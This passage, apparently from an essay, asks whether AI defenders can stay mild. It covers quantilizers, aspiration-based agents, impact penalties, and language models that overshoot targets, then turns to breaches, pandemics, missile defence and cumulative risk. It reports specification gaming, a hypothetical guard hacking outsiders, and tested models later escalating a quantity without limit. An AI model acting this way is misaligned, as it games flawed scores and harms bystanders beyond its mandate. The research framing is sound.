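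Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simple games with flawed scores. In one, a program controlling a simulated hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, although the real aim was to move forward without falling. The program that maximized the flawed score leaned until it fell. In all three games, quantilizers did better than the maximizer at what the designer wanted. Compared with plain imitation of the human demonstrations, they did clearly better in the hopping game with *q* = 0.01 but somewhat worse in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only one of the three where the theoretical guarantee applied.

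According to Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019), quantilizing is useful only if it is enough to do a small multiple better than the demonstrator. Whether defence meets this condition depends on how many things the defender has to get right.

### What mildness costs in a defence with many parts

Here is an original example, with invented numbers. A network has 50 parts, and the defence works only if the guard protects every one of them correctly. The security team gets each part right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. A whole plan from the team therefore works with probability

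0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

To be almost certain of success, a quantilizer has to pick only from this best half a percent. Setting *q* to about 0.005 does this, but raises the bound on expected harm to about 194 times the team's level. If the team's plans have a 1 in 100,000 chance of shutting down intensive care, the guarantee only limits the guard's chance to about 1 in 500. With 200 parts, the team's plans work less than once in a billion attempts, so the bound on harm is more than a billion times the team's level and the guarantee is worthless.

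Now suppose the defence has three layers, any one of which is enough to stop an attack, and the team again gets each right 90 percent of the time. All three fail together only once in 1,000 attempts, so the guard can meet the hospital's target with *q* = 1, by imitating the team.

Layers also help when the network has many parts. If each of the 50 parts has three independent layers, a plan from the team works with probability 0.999⁵⁰, or about 0.95. The guard then needs a *q* of about 0.95, and the bound on harm rises by only 5 percent. With 200 parts, the bound rises by about 22 percent, compared with more than a billionfold without the extra layers. A flaw that defeats several layers at once would make the result worse.

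The factor of 194 is also a worst case. It applies only if all the harm comes from plans that get every part right, which could happen if the harm depended on a particular combination of actions, as in the share-trading example. If the harm from each part depends only on what the guard does to that part, and the total harm is the sum, the expected harm is at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times the team's, however many parts there are. The guard behaves the same way in both cases, but a hospital that isolates its systems from one another can be more confident in the lower figure.

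An agent can stay restrained with very little added risk of failure when the defence has spare layers and separate parts. If a single mistake anywhere is fatal, the agent has to either search through very unusual plans or accept a high chance of failure.

### Aiming for a level

A satisficer told to get at least a certain amount is still free to get as much as possible. SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, removes this freedom by giving its agents an "aspiration", a value that their average result must equal. The agent uses its model of the world to calculate the highest and lowest average results it could achieve, and it can meet any aspiration between them.

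An agent could meet a target on average by choosing randomly between maximizing and minimizing. Heitzig and colleagues point out that an AI told to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature might then cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities chosen to make the average temperature right. Their own method works one step at a time. The agent picks one action expected to bring it to the target or below, and another expected to bring it to the target or above. It chooses randomly between them, with probabilities that make the expected result equal the target, and then adjusts the target for the next step. They proved that the average result equals the original target if the agent's model of its environment is correct.

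Individual results can still vary. Suppose an agent can buy at most one apple on each of two days and aims for one in total. Under the basic method, the agent may toss a coin each day, which gives zero, one or two apples with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, even though it could have bought exactly one.

An exact target also suits defence poorly. If ordinary precautions already give the hospital a 0.9999 chance of a breach-free year, a guard aiming for exactly 0.999 would have to weaken them. The project's agents can aim for a range instead, and for a hospital the sensible range runs from 0.999 to the highest chance the guard can achieve. This is a form of satisficing, as Heitzig and colleagues note, but the agents also use extra criteria to choose among the acceptable plans, and those criteria are what would keep the guard mild.

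Finding good criteria is hard. In one example, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can pick up to six a day. One criterion meant to prevent extreme actions made it pick the maximum on the first two days. A similar one made it do nothing for four days and then rush. Both criteria covered only one step ahead, and the researchers are studying others that cover more. They also warn that pushing even a good criterion to its limit would be another form of maximizing.

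The project has not yet addressed the possibility that an agent gets someone else to maximize for it, so Armstrong's first objection still applies. Its designs also require people to write the decision rule explicitly instead of letting it emerge from training, which rules out a guard that is a single large neural network.

### Making every step cost something

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks strong optimization can make an AI more restrained if its task is limited in time and scope and its score penalizes resource use and side effects. The AI then looks for the least disruptive way to finish that uses the fewest resources. In his *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, optimizing a bounded task means using as few resources as possible. Drexler agrees that an AI with an unlimited goal would tend to seek resources and protect itself, but denies that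 high capability requires such goals.

This approach fills the gap that Armstrong found in satisficing, because it defines the "minimum required". Suppose the hospital's guard must meet the 1 in 1,000 target at the lowest total cost, and has three plans:

| Plan | Yearly risk of a breach | Direct cost | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone codes and an isolated records server | 1 in 1,000 | $300,000 | None |
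| The same, plus hacking possible attackers | 1 in 2,000 | $350,000 | $1 million |
| An isolated records server and hacking, without phone codes | 1 in 1,000 | $250,000 | $1 million |

A guard that minimizes the total cost chooses the first plan. It has no reason to pay for the second, because it gains nothing from a lower risk. But if the hospital forgot to count harm to others, the third plan would look cheapest and the guard would hack people to save $50,000. Strong optimization makes such omissions more dangerous, because the guard searches hard for anything useful that isn't counted as a cost. LessWrong's entry similarly warns that an agent trying to reduce its impact as close to zero as possible is likely to find any subtle flaw in the measure of impact.

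Turner's thesis describes attainable utility preservation, a way to penalize side effects without listing them all. The method penalizes an agent whenever an action changes its ability to achieve a set of other goals. In simple simulated worlds, agents behaved cautiously even when those goals were randomly generated. A guard that took over strangers' computers would greatly increase its ability to do other things, so it would receive a large penalty. Turner doesn't present this as a reliable way to stop AI from seeking power.

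A frugal guard also has a reason to do no more than it thinks the target requires. If it compares thousands of plans and picks the one that seems to meet the target with the fewest resources, it will tend to pick one whose risk it has underestimated. The hospital could leave a margin for this error by ordering the guard to aim for a risk of 1 in 2,000.

Drexler would also divide the work among several AI systems. Some would propose plans and others would criticize them. People would choose among the plans, and other systems would carry out limited tasks with fixed budgets and powers. At the hospital, the system that looked for flaws would have no power to disconnect machines, and a plan to attack suspects would need a person's approval. This is much slower than a guard acting alone, which matters if an intruder can reach the patient records in minutes. The hospital could approve a short list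 of emergency actions in advance, such as disconnecting the records server, and keep human approval for everything else.

### Whether language models hold a target

A hospital today would probably build its guard from a large language model, which has no explicit rule for choosing actions. Training might teach the model to treat "1 in 1,000 is enough" as a reason to stop, or it might teach a general habit of trying to improve every number.

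Roland Pihlakas and colleagues tested language models for this habit in 2025 and posted their results on LessWrong. The models were given simple tasks with many steps, based on ideas from biology and economics. In some tasks they had to keep a quantity near a set level, much as a body regulates its temperature. The models often did well at first, but in some runs they later began to increase the quantity without limit, or pursued one goal and neglected the others.

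The tasks were much simpler than defending a network. Current models are far more capable than those of early 2025 and may do better, but the timing of the failures is a concern for any goal that an agent has to maintain, because a defending agent could hold its target throughout a short trial and start to overreach months later.

In December 2025 Pihlakas proposed training AI systems with "concave" scores, in which each further gain is worth less than the one before. This encourages a system with several goals to work on whichever it has neglected most. But it wouldn't stop a guard whose only goal is to prevent breaches, because even a tiny gain is still better than none. The hospital would also have to reward the guard for things like leaving doctors' access alone.

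Before relying on a guard, the hospital could test it on a copy of the network that already meets the target. The guard should have plenty of unspent money and some powers it doesn't need, and the test should run for several simulated months to see whether the guard keeps adding protection. The testers should also weaken the network from time to time, because otherwise a guard that never did anything would pass.

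## Whether protecting a society is bounded

Suppose 10,000 hospitals, banks and power companies each had a guard that reduced the chance of a breach to 1 in 1,000 a year and then stopped trying to lower it. Attackers would still breach about ten of them a year, and the chance of a year without any breaches would be about 1 in 22,000. A society can tolerate ten breaches a year if it can contain each one, so its goal could still be bounded if it sets a limit on total harm. But some organizations will never install a good guard, nobody can set a target for the whole society, and the society can never stop defending itself.

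### Organizations that patch late

Murphy and Stone call organizations "trailing-edge" if they run old software, have too few security staff and install fixes late. In the British survey they cite, only 40 percent of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Only 19 percent had given staff any cybersecurity training in the year before the survey.

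A few such organizations can account for most of a society's breaches. If 1,000 of the 10,000 organizations each have a 10 percent yearly risk of a breach and the rest meet the target, attackers will breach about 109 organizations a year, about 100 of them from the careless group. Even perfect security at the other 9,000 would prevent only about nine breaches a year.

In 2017 an ordinary oversight let attackers steal records on about 148 million people from the American credit agency Equifax. They used a software flaw that the software's maker had announced two months before the attack began. Equifax had started installing the fix at once, but missed one old web application because it relied on employees to know what software each system ran. An audit years earlier had recommended an accurate inventory and automatic patching. Equifax took 76 days to notice the intruders. Listing a company's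 computers is a finite job, so the breach is evidence that organizations leave such jobs unfinished, rather than that defence has no end.

Many careless organizations have escaped attack because there were too few skilled attackers to target them all. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove this protection, because one person will be able to run many attacks, people with little training will be able to carry them out, and investigators will lose clues such as reused code and attackers' working hours. Suppose a gang expects to make $5,000 from attacking a small clinic. It won't attack if the skilled labour costs $20,000, but it will if AI can do the work for $500. The clinic then needs better security even though nothing about the clinic has changed.

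AI can also help such organizations keep an inventory and spot intruders. Murphy and Stone expect defenders to eventually gain a decisive advantage in detection. But each organization has to fit the tools to its own systems, which can take years, and a wave of attacks could leave them competing for the same few experts.

Much of the harm also falls on other people. The WannaCry worm caused more than $4 billion in losses in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, though its victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. An organization that follows the Gordon-Loeb rule and counts only its own losses will spend less on security than everyone else needs it to. A government can correct this by making organizations pay for the harm they fail to prevent or by setting a minimum standard, but then somebody has to decide how much security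 is enough, and the people it protects may disagree.

### Deceiving people

Murphy and Stone say that attacks on trailing-edge organizations often succeed because of human failures rather than a brilliant new exploit. An attacker can persuade an employee to hand over a password, as in Saxe's example of the worm. Writing a convincing message to each target used to take a skilled person's time, and AI can now do much of that work.

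Training employees to spot deceptive messages gives a large organisation only limited protection. Suppose a well-written message fools 1 person in 1,000, and an attacker sends it to all 5,000 employees of a hospital. The chance that it fools at least one of them is 99.3 percent. If training makes each employee half as likely to be fooled, the chance is still 92 percent. It falls to 1 in 1,000 only if the message fools no more than 1 person in 5 million. Nobody can make every employee immune to every false story in the way that programmers can remove a flaw from every copy of a program.

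The hospital can do better by limiting what a deceived employee can give away. Murphy and Stone criticize systems that give people broad powers they don't need for their jobs. If two particular managers must both approve any bulk export of patient records, and each independently falls for a trick 1 time in 1,000, both will be fooled 1 time in a million. The hospital could then face 1,000 attempts a year and still meet its target. But the managers' mistakes may not be independent, because a story good enough to fool one may well fool the other.

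A whole society is harder to protect this way. A bank can delay a large transfer so that a customer has time to reconsider, but people must remain free to give their money away and to decide what to believe. Nobody can remove those freedoms the way a hospital can restrict access to its records. A society can therefore reduce fraud and false rumours and recover from them, but it probably can't eliminate them.

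### Protection that works against many pathogens

Defence against pandemics depends heavily on whether each new disease needs a new response. A vaccine has to match its pathogen, so an attacker who releases a different pathogen forces the defender to develop another vaccine. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, doubts that vaccines could arrive in time. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, he said that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected half of Europe within 100 days of its first sequencing. Even the ambitious plan to produce vaccines in 100 days would be too slow for a virus released at several airports at once.

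Respirators, cleaner air and germicidal light block infection even when nobody knows which pathogen is spreading. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) proposes respirators for essential workers. In the United States, people who supply food, water, energy and law enforcement make up 4.6 percent of the population, and adding healthcare and critical manufacturing brings the total to just over 10 percent. Esvelt estimates that equipping one person in seven would cost less than $300 per person, including distribution. However, in 2022 developers still had to produce respirators comfortable enough to wear all day and prove that they worked reliably.

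Cleaner air protects people who take no precautions. Aircraft replace their cabin air more than 20 times an hour, and passengers were considerably safer from COVID-19 there than in other indoor spaces. Bringing ordinary buildings up to that level is expensive and often noisy.

Far-UVC light, which is ultraviolet light with a wavelength of about 200 to 230 nanometres, may be a cheaper way to get a similar result. It kills viruses and bacteria but doesn't seem to penetrate the outermost layer of human skin and eyes. A dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre removes about 90 percent of the pathogens in the air or on a surface. One American guideline allows 478 millijoules per square centimetre a day on the skin. At that limit, spread over eight hours, the light delivers about 1 millijoule per square centimetre a minute, enough to remove about 90 percent of pathogens every minute or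 two.

That is fast enough for particles that drift across a room, but not for droplets that pass between two people in conversation. Esvelt estimates that at this level the light would remove only about 5 percent of pathogens in droplets within a second. He therefore expects the lamps alone to fail against a new disease as contagious as measles. Much brighter lights that switch on when people speak or cough might remove about 90 percent, but researchers would first have to show that the higher doses are safe. The LEDs for such lights would also have to become at least 50 times more efficient to compete on price.

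The existing lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for every 100 square metres. Infectious disease costs the American economy about $2,000 per worker per year, so if ten workers share that space, the lamps would have to prevent between half and all of those losses to pay for themselves. When Esvelt wrote, international safety guidelines were about 20 times stricter than the American guideline, and nobody had tested how much the light reduces transmission between people. He proposed testing this by installing lamps at many sites, switching them on at a random half and comparing infections over a year.

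If the measures work, they offer a natural threshold, which network security lacks. An outbreak shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If a disease would otherwise spread from each person to *R* others, protection has to block more than 1 − 1/*R* of infections. That is 67 percent for a disease with an *R* of 3 and 93 percent for one with an *R* of 15, which is typical of measles. Measures can be combined, so if clean air blocks 60 percent of infections and respirators block 60 percent of the rest, together they block 84 percent.

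Below the threshold, a defender doesn't have to stop every infection. If each case leads to half a case on average, a release infects about two people in total for every person it infects directly, and 100 releases do about 100 times as much harm as one. Attackers could still choose a more contagious disease, or one that spreads by a route the measures don't cover. Respirators would do nothing against a virus like HIV, which can also spread for years before anyone notices. Esvelt proposes looking for such threats by sequencing all the genetic material in samples such as airport wastewater, which would cost a couple of billion dollars a year.

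### Missile defence and Nitze's test

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme intended to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Soviet Union replied that it would have to build more missiles to get through, according to a 1985 personal note in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the arms talks.

That February, Reagan's arms control adviser Paul Nitze set three conditions for building any such defence. It had to work, it had to survive an attack on itself, and it had to be "cost effective at the margin". Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, quotes Nitze's explanation that extra defence must be cheap enough to leave the other side no incentive to add missiles. In 1986 Nitze restated the condition as a comparison of costs. If *d* is what the defender pays to offset an addition to the attack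 and *a* is what the addition costs the attacker, the defence passes when

*d* < *a*

Suppose a missile costs $2 million and the defender needs two interceptors at $3 million each to stop it reliably. Another 100 missiles cost the attacker $200 million and the defender $600 million, so the attacker gains by continuing. If interceptors cost $500,000 each, the defender would pay $100 million, and the attacker would do better to spend its money on something else.

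SDI ended before anyone could settle the question by building it. Nitze later wrote that American technology couldn't meet his condition at the time, though he hoped for a breakthrough or for leverage in the arms talks. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush gave the programme the easier task of stopping limited strikes. Two years later the Defense Department renamed its missile defence organization and made short-range missiles its first priority. By then the government had spent $30.4 billion, according to *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. Lang (2018), in the Army's *SMDC History*, attributes the end of SDI to the collapse of the Soviet Union. The programme's goal had narrowed largely because its main opponent had disappeared.

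The United States is now trying again with Golden Dome, a planned shield against many kinds of missile. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system broadly like the one President Trump ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The most expensive part would be a fleet of armed satellites meant to hit missiles in the first few minutes of flight. DefenseScoop's *CBO estimates Golden Dome-like missile shield could cost $1.2T over 2 decades* (2026) reports that engaging just ten intercontinental missiles would take 7,800 satellites and $720 billion. Air resistance in their low orbits would limit the satellites' life to five years, so the government would need to replace nearly 1,600 a year (*CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*, 2026).

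That comes to $72 billion per missile. If the number of satellites must grow in proportion to the number of missiles, an attacker who builds one more missile can force the United States to spend another $72 billion, far more than the missile would cost. The budget office concluded that a full-scale attack by a major power could overwhelm the whole system.

The Defense Department has released few details, so the estimate may not match what it builds. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, says it will cost no more than $185 billion and has offered to drop the space interceptors if they prove unaffordable. At a September hearing, Senator Angus King doubted that nationwide coverage was possible and asked "who is protected and who isn't?" (Novelly, 2026, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*).

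Costlow argues that failing Nitze's condition should not by itself rule out a defence. An American aircraft carrier costs about $13 billion and a far cheaper weapon could probably sink it, but the United States still builds carriers. If interceptors stopped ten North Korean warheads on their way to American cities, nobody would complain that they had cost more than the warheads. Costlow adds that an attacker may not know the true costs, or may have no money for more missiles.

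These are good reasons to buy a defence that fails the test, but they don't show that the contest will settle. A defender who has to spend $10 for every $1 the attacker spends can still hold out if it has 100 times as much money. It can't hold out against an equally rich opponent who is determined to get through. The same comparison works for other contests:

| Contest | What the attacker adds | What the defender must add | Does it pass? |
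|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption against brute force | A thousand times as much computing | Ten bits of key | Yes |
| Independent layers of defence | A million times as many attempts | 16 or 17 layers | Yes, if layers are cheap |
| Random testing under Anderson's law | One hour of searching | 1,000 hours of testing, for a 1 in 1,000 target | No |
| Vaccines | One new pathogen | A new vaccine, in time to use it | Probably not |
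| Respirators and clean air | One new airborne pathogen | Nothing, unless it is more contagious | Yes, if they work as hoped |
| Interceptors in space | One more missile | About $72 billion of satellites | No |

A society faces all these contests at once, and attackers can choose the ones it is losing. Good encryption does not protect against a virus. The society's defence as a whole is therefore bounded only if the society can also limit the harm from contests that fail the test, for example by deterring attackers or keeping dangerous materials from them.

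### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Some future technology might make that impossible. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing what is inside. A "black ball" is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade, according to *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of his argument.

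Bostrom's best-known example is "easy nukes", a world in which individuals or small groups could make weapons of mass destruction from ordinary materials. Suppose a million people could make such a weapon and 1 in 100,000 of them tries each year, which makes ten attempts a year. To keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, governments could let only about 1 attempt in 10,000 succeed. Ordinary policing mostly acts after a crime and falls far short of this standard. Bostrom argued that stopping nearly every attempt might require constant surveillance of everyone, which would be pre-emptive defence applied to the whole population. He argued that dealing with dangers that come from states might also require a stronger form of global government.

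Critics sometimes overlook that Bostrom's claim is conditional. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay that attacks the hypothesis, points out that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single malicious use of biotechnology could kill billions. Bostrom also discusses the dangers of surveillance, and holds that the case for surveillance is only as strong as the case for the hypothesis.

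*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. If only 1 in 100 million of those able to build the weapon would try, there would be one attempt every 100 years, and governments would have to stop 90 percent of attempts instead of 99.99 percent. But nobody knows the true figure, and a few people would be enough to change the result. Esvelt gives the example of Seiichi Endo, a trained virologist who ran the biological weapons programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance.

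Even if a black ball exists, surveillance may not be the only answer. In reply to a comment, the essayist said that very good vaccines or protective equipment would also be enough. Esvelt's proposals are similar. He thinks that screening every order for synthetic DNA could cut unauthorized access to dangerous viruses more than a hundredfold. If screening made successful attempts 100 times rarer, and respirators and clean air stopped 99 percent of the rest from causing a catastrophe, together they would meet the 1 in 10,000 standard without anyone watching the whole population. The 99 percent figure is invented, though, and no comparable protection may exist for other technologies.

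A government that could watch everyone all the time could also use that power to crush all opposition, perhaps permanently. If the chance of this were 1 in 1,000 a year, surveillance alone would use up the society's whole allowance of risk.

### Risk that accumulates over time

A risk of 1 in 1,000 a year sounds small, but a society has no end date. If the yearly risk of a final catastrophe stays at 0.1 percent, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Compare a society that starts with a risk ten times as high, 1 percent a year, but halves it every decade:

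| Years survived | Constant risk of 0.1 percent | Risk of 1 percent, halved every decade |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 82% |

The society that keeps improving is worse off for about the first 200 years and far better off after that. If *p*ₜ is the risk in year *t* for a society that has survived until then, the chance of surviving for ever is

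(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × (1 − *p*₃) × …

Each factor 1 − *p* is at most e^(−*p*), so the product is at most e^(−(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + …)). If the yearly risks add up to infinity, the chance of surviving for ever is therefore zero. If they add up to a finite number, and no single year is certain to bring disaster, the chance is above zero. In the example, the sum is 10 × (0.01 + 0.005 + 0.0025 + …) = 0.2, so the bound is e^(−0.2), or about 0.82.

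If the yearly risk to a society falls too slowly, the society's chance of survival still shrinks towards zero over time. Suppose the risk is 1 in 100 in the first year, 1 in 101 in the second, 1 in 102 in the third, and so on. The chance of surviving *T* years is then 99/(99 + *T*). After 900 years the yearly risk has dropped to about 0.1 percent, but the chance of having survived that long is only about 10 percent.

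These calculations matter only for disasters that a society can't recover from. A society can accept a steady rate of hospital breaches, frauds and even small epidemics indefinitely, because it can repair the damage each time. A satisficing defender with a fixed yearly target is well suited to such harms. But if the target allows a fixed yearly chance of extinction or permanent collapse, however small, disaster becomes almost certain over time.

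The defender can avoid this without becoming a maximizer. The society could cap its total risk for all time, at 20 percent for example, and allow half of the remaining risk in each decade. The defender could still stop adding protection once it met the current decade's limit, but that limit would halve every decade, from 10 percent in the first to 5 percent in the second and so on.

Whether a society could afford this depends on what each halving costs. If every halving costs the same, as with cheap independent layers, the yearly bill rises by a fixed amount each decade, and a growing economy can pay it easily. If each halving costs twice as much as the last, the bill grows by about 7 percent a year, which an economy growing by 2 percent a year can't sustain for long.

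Even holding the risk constant may take more effort over time. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe how dangerous capabilities spread as training AI becomes cheaper. Training an image classifier to a certain accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. If the number of people able to attempt a catastrophic attack doubled every two years and defences stayed the same, a yearly risk of 0.1 percent would rise to about 3 percent in ten years. The developers who spend most on computing will usually reach a dangerous capability first, which gives defenders some time to prepare. But Pilz and colleagues warn that in fields such as biotechnology, attackers may have such a large advantage that defenders can't protect against them even with a better model.

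The outlook is less bleak if a society is unsure of its risk. Suppose its defences are equally likely to have removed the danger completely or to have left a risk of 1 percent a year. The average risk is 0.5 percent a year, and a society that faced exactly that risk every year would have less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. But this society's chance is about 50 percent, because it survives if its defences have removed the danger. A design that might eliminate a danger for good can therefore be worth more in the long run than one that reliably reduces it somewhat.

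A society could also plan for a shorter period. At a risk of 0.1 percent a year, it has about a 90 percent chance of surviving the next century, and by then its successors may have better ways to reduce the risk. But they would have to use those methods, and they might see little reason to change the target if the defender had met it every year for a century.
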